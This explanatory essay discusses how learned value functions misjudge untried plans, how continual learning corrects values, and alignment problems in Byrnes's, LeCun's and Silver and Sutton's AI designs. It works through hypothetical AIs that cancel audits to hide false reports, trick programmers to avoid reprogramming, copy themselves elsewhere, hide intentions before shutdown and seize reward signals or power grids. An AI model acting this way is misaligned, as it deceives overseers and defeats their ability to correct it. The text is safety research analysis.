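An agent can value a plan it has never tried by drawing on the values it has learned for the plan's familiar parts, and much of the time this works well. Without this ability, it would never do anything new on purpose. For example, someone who likes prinsesstårta and hears that a new bakery sells it will want to go there, though she has never been.

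But suppose the report-writing AI considers cancelling the annual audit, so that nobody finds the errors in a report the operator likes. "The operator is pleased" contributes 0.75. Audits never came up in training, so "cancel the audit" still has its starting weight of 0, and the plan scores 0.75, even though a person would think cancelling the audit was the worst part of it. In a neural network the contribution wouldn't be exactly 0, because the network would probably respond to some resemblance between audits and things in its training, and the size of the contribution would depend on which resemblance it had picked up.

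As with the prize-winner's plates, a plan's score also depends on the concepts the agent uses to think about it. Byrnes illustrates this with the old joke that I am firm while you are obstinate. If the AI thinks of cancelling the audit as saving the operator's time, and saving time has a weight of 0.3, the plan's score rises to 1.05, even though the plan would lead to the same events. That score is higher than the one for an honest report that the operator likes.

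Byrnes thinks the value function's errors about untried plans will be an especially severe problem for AGI, because an AGI could think of so many things it has never done, such as killing its operator, hacking into its own reward signal or opening a wormhole. He writes that coming up with new ideas is the essence of intelligence, and that new ideas are where the value function is "most out on a limb and prone to error".

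### Why searching harder can make it worse

Suppose the AI has 100 possible plans for its next report. The value function scores 99 of them correctly, all at 0.9 or less. It scores the other one at 1.2, but that plan would bring a reward of −1. The average error is only 0.022. If the AI picked a plan at random, it would pick the bad one 1% of the time. If it thought of ten plans at random and took the one with the highest score, it would pick the bad one 10% of the time. If it considered all 100, it would pick the bad one every time.

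Decision analysts know a milder form of this effect. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth 0, and estimates with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the chooser gets 0.85 less than expected. The average disappointment rises to about 2 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

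The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error, and the true effect was larger and faded more slowly than they had first reported.

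In these examples, the estimates are all equally unreliable, so choosing the option with the highest estimate is still best, even though the chooser will be too optimistic about it. The choice can be a bad one when some estimates are less reliable than others. If the value function is accurate about familiar plans but makes large errors about strange ones, the highest score will tend to belong to a strange plan that the value function has overestimated.

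Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate according to how unreliable it is, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose plans in general have values that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the adjusted estimate is

estimate × 1 / (1 + σ²)

A familiar plan with an estimate of 1 and a σ of 0.5 is adjusted to 0.8. An unfamiliar plan with an estimate of 3 and a σ of 2 is adjusted to 0.6, so the familiar plan ranks higher. A learned value function may do some of this without the formula, since a concept rarely encountered in training keeps a weight close to its initial value. But the adjustment requires a reasonable estimate of σ, and in the audit example the AI has no sign that it is missing anything. The formula also assumes that errors are random, whereas the report-writing AI overrates every plan for an inaccurate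 report that pleases the operator.

### Overestimation in programs that plan

Researchers have measured this kind of error in reinforcement learning for decades. Many forms of TD learning update their values using the estimate for the best action in the next situation, so overestimates affect learning as well as the choice of action, and they spread from state to state. Thrun and Schwartz described the problem in 1993. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed keeping two estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to score it, and in 2016 he and his colleagues applied this method to deep neural networks. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues popularized a blunter fix for actor-critic programs by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

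TD-MPC2, the best-known of the recent programs that plan with a learned world model, uses the planning score described earlier, with a horizon H of only a few steps. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's learned values with the average discounted reward that simulated robots then collected in 100 episodes.

| Task | Dimensions of the robot's actions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
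| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The errors were much larger when the agent had more ways to move, and in those cases they did not shrink with further training.

Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch inside the program. The planner chooses the actions, but the value function learns to predict how well a separate policy network would do, and the planner seldom visits the states that network would reach. They illustrate this with a graph of six states, including two endings. The value function overrates the worse ending. An agent that starts on the left sees a reward of 10 one step ahead and always takes it, so it never visits the overrated ending or finds the error. The error then misleads it when it starts on the right. A simple greedy agent would have gone straight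 to the overrated ending and discovered the error.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a planner to MR.Q, a program that already worked well without one. Planning lowered its score on 16 of the 17 tasks they examined closely, in one case by 757 points out of a possible 1,000. MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which planning generally helped, so a poor world model, the usual explanation, doesn't seem to account for the drop. The two programs' value functions did differ. Once the planner chose the actions, MR.Q's value function overestimated rewards in nearly every task, and planning helped only on the task with the least overestimation.

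They then trained ten value functions and scored each plan by the lowest of the ten. A plan now needed a high value from all ten, so an error in one could no longer make a bad plan score well. Adding the planner had cut the average score on a standard set of simulated robots from 1.46 to 0.67, and using the ten value functions raised it to 1.54. On humanoid robots with hands, where planning had helped slightly, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.58. On a third set, the fix recovered most of the loss but did no better than MR.Q without planning.

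Other work on planning shows less of a problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, including one that improves its plan by following gradients, which could make it better at finding flaws in the learned model. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward by about 2 points for every planner, and the gap grew only a little when the planners looked 30 steps ahead instead of 10. There was no evidence that combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Much of the overestimate was by design, because the value function had been fitted to the high end of past results.

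Learned estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 greatly underestimates its rewards when it trains without a planner, apparently because it never comes across the better actions. Training with a planner that tries many random plans partly corrected the estimates, so search can help find errors as well as cause them.

The accuracy of the value function seems to matter more than the accuracy of the rest of the world model. In *VPFlow* (2026), a simulated ant got through a maze although its model predicted its next states badly, because the model still predicted the value of those states well. Some engineers also limit which actions the planner considers. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026), which corrects a robot while it works, considers only actions close to what the robot would have done anyway, because implausible ones "yield exploitable prediction errors".

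These results support the claim that a planner seeks out whatever its value function overrates, at least in simulated robots that look a few steps ahead. They provide much less evidence about what Byrnes fears. The robots' value functions were wrong about how much reward they would collect, and nothing suggests that the errors added up to a goal. A humanoid that overestimates its reward for running by a factor of twenty tends to fall over, whereas the report-writing AI's errors all push it towards pleasing the operator. It would pursue that goal competently in new situations, as the game-playing agents in Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiments pursued the wrong goals.

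### When the concepts change

So far the concepts have stayed the same while the plans changed. But a brain-like AGI's values are attached to concepts in its world model, which it would also revise as it learned. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its model and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one.

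In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics. Atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects in its new model, and may not appear there at all, so the agent has to work out what it was trying to do.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate an agent's goal into a new model of the world, and tried it on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for a mapping between the two models such that translating a position, taking a step and translating back gives nearly the same predictions as taking the step without translating. The best mapping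 it found matched the ends to the ends, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle position was matched about half to the old second and half to the old third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5. Preferring the fourth is defensible, but someone who thought of the goal as "two steps from the left-hand end" would have chosen the third. In the old model, "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right" were the same position, so the goal was ambiguous between them.

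De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large models. He notes that an agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own inputs, such as a reward channel, because those stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because designers care about the world, not the channel, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

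Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI could easily have such a crisis. Suppose its goal is to do what its operator wants, and it at first thinks of the operator as a single rational agent. Later it learns that his desires contradict one another and change with the setting, and that he has a brain made of neurons. Its goal may still be to do what he wants, but it is no longer clear what that refers to. In the worst case Byrnes imagines, the AGI is scrupulously helpful for seven years and people trust it with more and more. Then it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

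The example of the rocks is far-fetched, but the same problem could realistically arise with the operator's wants. If the report-writing AI came to distinguish the operator's relief at meeting a deadline from satisfaction with good work, it would have to divide the 0.75 on "the operator is pleased" between them. If the two had always occurred together, its past rewards would not determine how to divide it. An agent that is still learning might get new rewards that did, but de Blanc's agent can't, because its goal is fixed.

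People go through something similar when they lose their religion and conclude that they could never have got into heaven. Many of them still love their children and are kind to their neighbours. This is mildly reassuring, but they also keep their innate drives, which may be what sustains their other values.

### The case for predictable generalization

The most hopeful reply is that better concepts and wider experience would narrow the range of value functions that fit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, is its best-known defender. He argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities. He thinks it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. People also write a lot about their values, so a system that learns from human writing should form good concepts of those values along with the rest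 of its world model.

When the value function scores a plan by adding up the weights of its concepts, the designers don't have to train it on every plan. Twenty concepts can combine into about a million plans, but twenty experiences with suitably different mixes of concepts are enough to fix all twenty weights, and the value function will then score the other plans correctly. In the example with the reports, a single accurate report that the operator disliked but that still earned a reward of 1 would rule out every row of the table except the last.

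Byrnes, too, expects an AGI to understand very well what its designers meant, but he doesn't think understanding a goal leads to adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them perfectly and still not eat our children. For Millidge's argument to work in a brain-like AGI, credit assignment would have to attach the value to the right concept, and blocking could prevent this if another concept had already received the credit.

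*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions makes a system that acts cleverly in training likely to act cleverly elsewhere, but does less to make a system that acts on human values in training do so elsewhere. Mistakes in reasoning tend to make an agent fail at whatever it is trying to do, but a wrong value need not cause any failure that the agent would notice.

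The reply also depends on whether the designers can separate the concepts in training. They can train the agent on accurate reports that the operator dislikes, but they cannot penalize a lie that nobody catches or give a reward without a reward signal. Wider training would therefore not rule out "don't get caught" or "get the reward signal".

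## Whether further experience corrects the values

The report-writing AI came to prefer the false report through training, which has so far been treated as finished. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning. If it submitted the false report, it would get a reward, and that reward would change the score of the next false report.

Suppose the operator likes a false report, then checks it, and the AI gets a reward of −1. It had expected 0.75, so the error is −1.75. With the learning rate still at 0.3, the weight on "the operator is pleased" falls by 0.525, from 0.75 to 0.225. The weight on "the report is accurate" stays at 0.25, because that concept wasn't active. A false report that the operator will like now scores 0.225 and an accurate one that he won't like scores 0.25, so after a single mistake the AI prefers the accurate report.

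The strongest reply to the worry about untried plans is that further experience usually corrects the values, and Byrnes makes it himself. In 2025 he wrote *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a preprint in which the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience. When a commenter complained that Byrnes had said too little about values that extend to new cases in strange ways, he answered that goal misgeneralization "usually corrects itself". If a plan looks good only because the value function has generalized badly, the agent carries it out, the reward function updates the value function, and the plan is no longer unfamiliar.

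The correction can also change how the AI scores plans it has not tried. Before the failed report, cancelling the audit scored 0.75, all of it from "the operator is pleased". It now scores 0.225, less than an honest report, so a small mistake has deterred the AI from a bigger one.

How fast this happens depends on the penalty. If the false report had earned 0 instead of −1, the weight would have fallen by 30% each time, to 0.525, 0.368, 0.257 and 0.180. The AI would have written four false reports before it preferred the honest one.

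### Correction towards the reward function

If the operator doesn't notice that the report is false and the AI gets a reward of 1, the weight on his pleasure rises from 0.75 to 0.825. An accurate report that he likes now scores 1.075 but still earns 1, so the next one slightly lowers both weights. If he never notices false reports, the weights end up at 1 for his pleasure and 0 for accuracy, the only pair that fits both kinds of report. The AI's predictions have then improved, but its values are further from what the designers wanted.

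Suppose instead that he catches a fraction p of the false reports, and that those earn −1 while the rest earn 1. The average reward is 1 − 2p, and in a long run of false reports the weight hovers around that figure. It stays above accuracy's 0.25 unless p is more than 0.375, so an operator who caught one false report in three would still leave the AI preferring to write them. (A cleverer agent would also learn to tell the lies he catches from the ones he misses.)

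Experience therefore pulls the values towards whatever the reward function rewards. Byrnes thinks capable learners get very close to it, and he cites human history as evidence. Nobody watching people 100,000 years ago would have predicted ice cream, video games, television or fentanyl. People found these things and kept going back to them because they strongly trigger innate drives.

Silver and Sutton suggest that when a user asks an AI to improve her fitness, its reward could depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that if a wearable tracker counts the steps, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent that at first valued her walks would find, after trying this once, that the shaker earned more reward.

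Silver and Sutton also propose adjusting the reward function based on users' feedback about how satisfied they are. Byrnes replies that the AI could then get a higher score by forcing people to give good feedback. The commenter doubted this, because an AI would be too weak to force anyone while its values were forming. Byrnes answered by comparing the AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Even after learning early on that losing its queen is bad, AlphaZero could still come to recognize a good queen sacrifice.

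If that is right, a good early habit is no more likely to last than a bad one. The process that corrects an agent's tendency to overrate false reports would also weaken its honesty if lying brought more reward.

On some questions, the reward function may not favor any answer. One person may conclude that all sentient minds matter, whatever they are made of, and another that only biological humans do. The commenter thought that no innate drive would correct either of them. Byrnes thinks one might, since just believing that a computer program is suffering may trigger social instincts. However, a machine would have such a drive only if somebody built it in.

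### Mistakes an agent can make only once

Reward arrives after the act, so for some acts the correction comes too late. Byrnes's examples are an agent that sends a copy of itself elsewhere and an agent that edits its own reward function.

Suppose the report-writing AI copies itself to an outside server so that it can please more operators, and the programmers give it a reward of −1. The weight in the original drops to 0.225, but the weight in the copy stays at 0.75 because nobody is training the copy. Or suppose the AI changes its reward function so that any report the operator likes earns 1. Its next false report then earns 1 even if he finds the errors. The learning rule works as before, but it now makes the AI keener on false reports.

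*More examples of goal misgeneralization* concludes that continual learning makes little difference. Whenever a system acts, we can treat everything it has experienced so far as its training and the present situation as the test. If its goal generalizes wrongly to that situation, it might do something that breaks the learning scheme.

Byrnes would accept that such acts exist, so the disagreement is largely about whether to judge by the typical mistake or the worst one. The worst one seems the better guide for an agent that might take control from its makers. If one overrated plan in a thousand is irreversible, an agent that carries out a thousand overrated plans has a 63% chance of carrying out at least one irreversible plan. Correction helps by reducing the number of overrated plans, as it did with the audit, but only if the reversible mistakes come first and involve the same concepts as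 the irreversible ones.

### Options the agent never tries

An agent tries the plans it overrates and learns that they are worse than it thought. It doesn't try the plans it underrates, so nothing raises their scores. Suppose an accurate report would earn a reward of 1 even if the operator disliked it, but the AI scores such a report at 0.25 and a false, pleasing one at 0.75. As long as the operator doesn't notice the false reports, the AI never writes an accurate one that he would dislike, and never learns that it would have earned just as much reward.

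Byrnes describes a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts some on, finds that it does nothing for her, and probably won't bother again. He uses the story to show that values follow reward. It also shows that the change in her values can last longer than the depression that caused it, because if she recovers, she won't find out that she likes jazz again until she plays some.

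Byrnes makes an exception for an agent that deliberately avoids certain experiences, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. Byrnes describes such people as in effect editing their reward function to agree with their values. The description suits naltrexone better, since disulfiram mostly adds a punishment.

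We would call these people sensible. But if a programmer had written their reward function and were relying on it to shape what they want, their own actions would have prevented it from doing so.

An agent can also unintentionally miss the experiences that would correct it. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why the simulated robots' overestimates did not shrink with further training. The effect did not require the program to understand its own training.

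### Values that protect themselves

An agent that understands its training may treat correction as an obstacle. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, but drops the idea because the thought scores badly, since cancer would then be less likely to be cured. It then considers tricking her so that it can continue its work. That thought scores well, so the AGI acts on it.

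AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining money and influence, and keeping one's present goals. Similarly, an old, exhausted novelist may want to stay alive so that she can finish her book.

The report-writing AI would not need any special wish to stay as it is in order to resist retraining. Suppose it learns that the programmers plan to retrain it to care only about accuracy. If it lets them, it expects to write accurate reports that the operator often dislikes, which score 0.25. If it avoids retraining, it expects to write reports that please him, which score 0.75, so it avoids retraining. But if he has already caught one false report before the AI learns of the plan, its weights are 0.225 for pleasing him and 0.25 for accuracy, and it would let the programmers go ahead. With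 a slightly smaller penalty for the false report, it would still have resisted.

Byrnes thinks this pattern comes from preferences about the future, especially about what happens weeks or months away, because only then does effort spent on staying in control have time to help satisfy them. People have such preferences alongside others, such as preferences about how to behave, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could have a mixture too. He doesn't think removing the long-range preferences would help, because an AGI without them would get little done and a less careful company would build one that had them.

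At present, programmers do much of the correcting. They train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change something and try again. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, a boat collected points by spinning in circles while on fire, which programmers can fix by adding rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this loop to work for quite a while and then fail abruptly, when an AI becomes good enough at planning to anticipate the programmers' reactions. An AI that expected to be turned off would hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. He suspects that programmers would also debug away any early warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment. This is reasoning about a future system, and he has no example of such a breakdown.

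### Wanting to want something

An agent might also object to its own values. Byrnes asks whether an AGI that is supposed to obey the law gives positive value to obeying the law, and whether it gives positive value to the thought "I value obeying the law."

If the AGI respects the law but doesn't want to, it has a reason to get rid of that respect. It could do this by hacking into itself or by choosing what to think about while credit assignment runs. Its respect for the law would be the machine version of what psychologists call an ego-dystonic motive, one that clashes with a person's view of herself. If the AGI doesn't respect the law but wants to, the designers should hope that it succeeds in changing itself.

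Byrnes expects that an AGI will usually want to have the desires it has. Suppose an AGI wants to obey the law and has no opinion about wanting to. Wanting to obey the law will lead it to obey the law, which it already likes, so it will come to like the wanting as well. People often have desires they wish they didn't have, as when smokers wish they didn't want a cigarette. Byrnes thinks nearly all such conflicts involve pride or shame about how other people see us. A machine without those feelings might have fewer such conflicts.

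This is good news only if the first answer is right. By the same reasoning, an AGI that wants to please its operator at the expense of the truth would also come to like having that desire.

### The handover

The value function starts out random, so the designers need it to change a great deal. Byrnes thinks the reason this is safe has to change partway through training. Early on, the AGI doesn't endorse the process changing its values, but it is too incompetent to interfere. Later it can interfere, so it has to endorse the process, or at least interfere only in ways people would approve of. It would then be corrigible, in the sense that it would want people to be able to turn it off, know what is going on and stay in control.

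Byrnes calls this handover "terrifying". He sets aside the option of making it impossible for even a very intelligent AGI to manipulate its own learning, which he thinks would be lovely but unrealistic.

If an agent can value only what it has a concept of, it can't endorse correction from the very beginning. It would first need the idea of programmers correcting it, and it would use the same idea to plan around them. That doesn't have to leave a dangerous gap, because the idea can come well before the ability to evade correction, just as a child knows what a school report is years before she could forge one. But the programmers would find it hard to tell whether the agent had come to endorse correction, since an AGI that welcomed it and one that was waiting for a chance to escape would behave the same as long as neither could avoid it.

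### The most rewarding plan of all

In a classic experiment, rats could press a lever to send a current through a wire in their brains. Some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. Wireheading, named after the wire, means triggering the reward signal directly instead of pursuing the things it was meant to track. An AGI might do this by overwriting the reward value stored in its memory.

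Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for an accurate report but could overwrite the reward number with its maximum, 100. If its value function predicted rewards perfectly, it would give the overwriting plan a score of 100, and the agent would carry it out. A score of 0 would be wrong about the reward the plan would bring, which is what inner misalignment means. If the plan is possible, the agent must therefore be either inner-misaligned or eager to wirehead, which Byrnes calls a Catch-22.

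He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it would do anything to get it. He expects a brain-like AGI to have the weak drive by default, because the concept of reward always gets some credit. He calls avoiding the strong drive "trivial and automatic", because credit assignment only has to have given positive value to something else at least once.

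How safe a weak drive is depends on the size of the agent's weights, and that argument doesn't limit them. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on the reward signal and 0.1 on accurate reports would have only a weak drive by this definition, but it would choose the signal whenever it had to choose between the two.

A better reason for hope is that the agent judges wireheading by its current values. Byrnes borrows a distinction from Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, between two kinds of agent that have a box that issues rewards. One kind predicts the box's output and tries to maximize it, so it will tamper with the box if it can. The other uses the box to score the futures it imagines. It gains nothing by tampering, because it scores the tampered future with the box as it is now. Byrnes thinks his agent is closer to the second kind, except that rewards keep adjusting the box.

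Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. But he thinks it wouldn't necessarily open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understood the wiring. Like Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, it would judge that plan by its present values and find it bad.

A commenter found this too delicate to rely on. A dim agent would enjoy watching videos of the button, a brighter one would want the real button, and a still brighter one would start to think about the wire. Byrnes replied that continual learning deals with the videos, because the agent watches one, gets no reward and loses interest. But continual learning would strengthen the agent's interest in the wire. If the agent ever shorted it and got a reward of 100, a learning rate of 0.3 would raise the weight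 on doing so from 0 to 30, which is forty times the 0.75 that the report-writing AI gives to pleasing its operator. Byrnes compares this to addiction. The agent is protected because it has never shorted the wire, and exploration or an accident could change that.

Byrnes thinks a wireheading AGI could be dangerous, though people sometimes assume it would be useless but harmless, like someone in the middle of a drug high. Before wireheading, it would expect people to shut it down and repair the fault, so it would favor plans that included first taking control of its surroundings or the power grid, or building another AI as a bodyguard.

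### Judging an update by what the designers wanted

At any moment, the value function scores some plans higher than others. Byrnes avoids the Catch-22 by calling an update good if it brings those scores closer to what the designer intended and bad if it takes them further away, instead of asking whether it makes the value function more accurate.

| What the AI did | Reward | Change in weight | Prediction | Values |
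|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a false report, and the operator noticed | −1 | "Pleased": 0.75 to 0.225 | Better | Closer to the designers' |
| Wrote a false report, and the operator didn't notice | 1 | "Pleased": 0.75 to 0.825 | Better | Further away |
| Wrote an accurate report, and the operator punished the bad news | −1 | "Accurate" (learning rate 0.1): 0.25 to 0.125 | Better | Further away |
| Seized the reward signal | 100 | "Seize the signal": 0 to 30 | Better | Further away |

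Each of the four updates improves the prediction for the kind of case that produced it, and in that respect increases inner alignment. The designers would want only the first. Byrnes accepts that an update in favour of secretly hacking the reward signal improves inner alignment, but says he doesn't want it.

This clarifies the problem but doesn't provide a method for solving it. The learning algorithm receives rewards, not the designer's intentions, so it can't distinguish the first row from the others. Byrnes says somebody needs to work out how to prevent the bad update, and he doesn't claim to know how. He also grants that the designer's intentions may be vague or even incoherent, in which case some updates would be neither good nor bad.

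The wireheading case also shows that designers don't always aim to get outer and inner alignment right separately. The reward function gives a high score to a hacked signal, which the designers never intended. A value function that scores hacking low mispredicts the reward, and this error cancels the first. Byrnes says that outer and inner failures could cancel out in theory, but that this is unlikely without a reason to expect it. In the wireheading case, the designers would be relying on such a cancellation.

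He still thinks the split between outer and inner alignment is an excellent place to start, but he doesn't expect two separate problems with two separate solutions. For example, if researchers could read an AGI's plans directly, they could compare its goals with their intentions without going through the reward function.

### How much of the worry is left

Strange extensions of learned values are less worrying for everyday plans than they first appear. If an agent keeps learning, acts on its mistakes and is scored accurately on them, most of those mistakes shouldn't last. Byrnes replied that the commenter was overstating the role of goal misgeneralization. He said his critique of Silver and Sutton focused on reward functions because their proposal got even those wrong.

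The commenter replied that an AI that became coherent enough would stop its values from changing further, and that it would eventually have to solve problems so hard that nobody could judge whether its answers were good. Byrnes mostly agreed. He called an AI's changes to itself an important special case of irreversible action, in which it matters a great deal how the AI has generalized from its past rewards. He also agreed that no reward function for judging good and bad behaviour could be relied on all the way to superintelligence.

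They left open how much correction an agent would get before it could prevent further changes to its values. If it made many small, recoverable mistakes first, and its overseers caught most of them, its values might be fairly good by then. In the toy example, one caught report was enough to change the AI's attitude to audits and retraining, but that was because a single weight decided everything. A real value function would have a vast number of weights, and the plans that matter most, such as copying itself, may have no small, harmless version for the agent to learn from.

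## Hardwired costs and learned critics in two published AI designs

Two prominent proposals for future AI differ on whether an agent's reward function should change while the agent runs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes keeping it fixed, while Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose letting users keep adjusting it. Byrnes has replied to both. He expects powerful AI to look roughly as these researchers describe, but he thinks neither plan would make it care about people or stay under human control.

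### The cost module

LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, describes an agent with six modules. One perceives the present state of the world, one predicts future states, one proposes actions and one remembers. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task in hand. The cost module scores states by how uncomfortable they are, and the agent tries to keep its discomfort low. The score for a state s is

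C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which is hardwired and measures discomfort right now. It is a reward function with the sign reversed. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. Each is a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

A robot's intrinsic terms might measure overloaded joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, and social drives such as pleasure in praise and in the joy of people nearby. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary by Meta AI, his employer at the time, adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints".

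To train the critic, the agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. Later the critic looks up an old state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time after it, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its prediction. If a robot leaves its charger with a nearly empty battery and stops an hour later, the critic learns to assign a high cost to leaving the charger too soon, though nothing is wrong at that moment. The agent can also store states it only imagined while planning and use them to train the critic.

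To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the states they would lead to and adds up C over those states. It revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and plans again. LeCun calls this Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy picks an action without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns by copying the plans found in Mode-2.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", because he fears that changing it could cause a "behavioral collapse" or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Byrnes thinks, for a similar reason, that the Steering Subsystem hardly learns.

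### What immutability leaves open

The hardwired cost in LeCun's design influences plans more than its counterpart in Byrnes's agent does, because it can score states that the world model has only predicted. It therefore helps choose a plan as well as train the critic. But the critic also scores those states, and its errors add up along the plan.

Suppose a robot compares two plans, each with four predicted states.

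| Plan | Intrinsic cost | Critic's prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 |
| Strange | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 6 |

The critic's predictions for the familiar plan are correct. It should predict 1.5 for each state of the strange plan, which would bring the total to 12, but it predicts 0 because it has no experience of such states. The robot therefore picks the strange plan, although the intrinsic cost alone favours the familiar one. The planning score used earlier counted the learned value once, at the end of the plan. Here it counts at every step, so looking further ahead doesn't reduce its influence.

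LeCun makes the terms of the intrinsic cost immutable, but this prevents drift only if the configurator, which sets the weights u and v, doesn't drift either. The configurator can change the weights so that the agent focuses on different things at different times, which is useful when a robot should ignore a low battery to put out a fire. But if a term with a weight of 1 adds 10 whenever the robot hurts somebody, it adds only 1 once the configurator has lowered that weight to 0.1.

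### A scorer for kindness

LeCun says little about how to write the social drives. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tried to fill in the details but warned that LeCun might have meant something else.

In his reconstruction, the robot first flails at random while its cameras record. Paid workers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The designers take a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight for pain, and train a neural network to predict the result for any frame. Then they freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

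Now suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. Byrnes thinks the frozen scorer might give this scene 10 out of 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. If the ratings are weighted equally and summed instead of averaged, with pain subtracted, the total is 40. An evening with a contented family might get 6 for interaction, 6 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 2 for pain, for a total of 22.

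Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would therefore buy heroin, for much the same reason that he isn't trying to get heroin himself. But he thinks a failure of this general kind is pretty likely.

The example combines several mistakes, and they enter the agent at different points:

- **The questions.** The drugged people really are in the robot's company, interacting with it and praising it. An honest rater who saw the scene would have to give high marks on those questions, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't help. The wrong objective entered when somebody chose the questions.
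- **The scorer.** The network has to rate frames unlike any that the workers saw. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys videos of happy people, starts to edit its own, and finds that certain odd textures make them wonderfully pleasing to watch on a loop. No worker would have given those frames a high rating.
- **The critic.** Even if the questions and the scorer were perfect, the critic would have to extend past intrinsic costs to plans that the robot had never tried, and it could underestimate the cost of a terrible one.

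Byrnes links the scorer to outer alignment and the critic to inner alignment. He says the robot itself searches for inputs that expose errors in either one. He notes that machine learning has no general defence against inputs chosen to fool a network.

Experience corrects the critic's error but not the scorer's. When the robot carries out a plan whose cost the critic underestimated, the intrinsic cost comes in higher than predicted and the critic adjusts. When the robot watches its textured video, the intrinsic cost is low, so the critic learns to predict a low cost and the robot seeks out more. The designers froze the scorer, which prevents learning from corrupting it but also from fixing its mistakes.

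One commenter pointed out that the actor can also fail, because it may not have learned to do what the critic favours. In LeCun's design, this could happen if the Mode-1 policy copied a plan before the critic learned that the plan was bad. The robot could then keep acting from habit until it next stopped to plan. Byrnes accepts that there may be other kinds of failure, but regards a planner that works as intended and pursues a bad plan as the central one.

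### Pixels, concepts and a moving target

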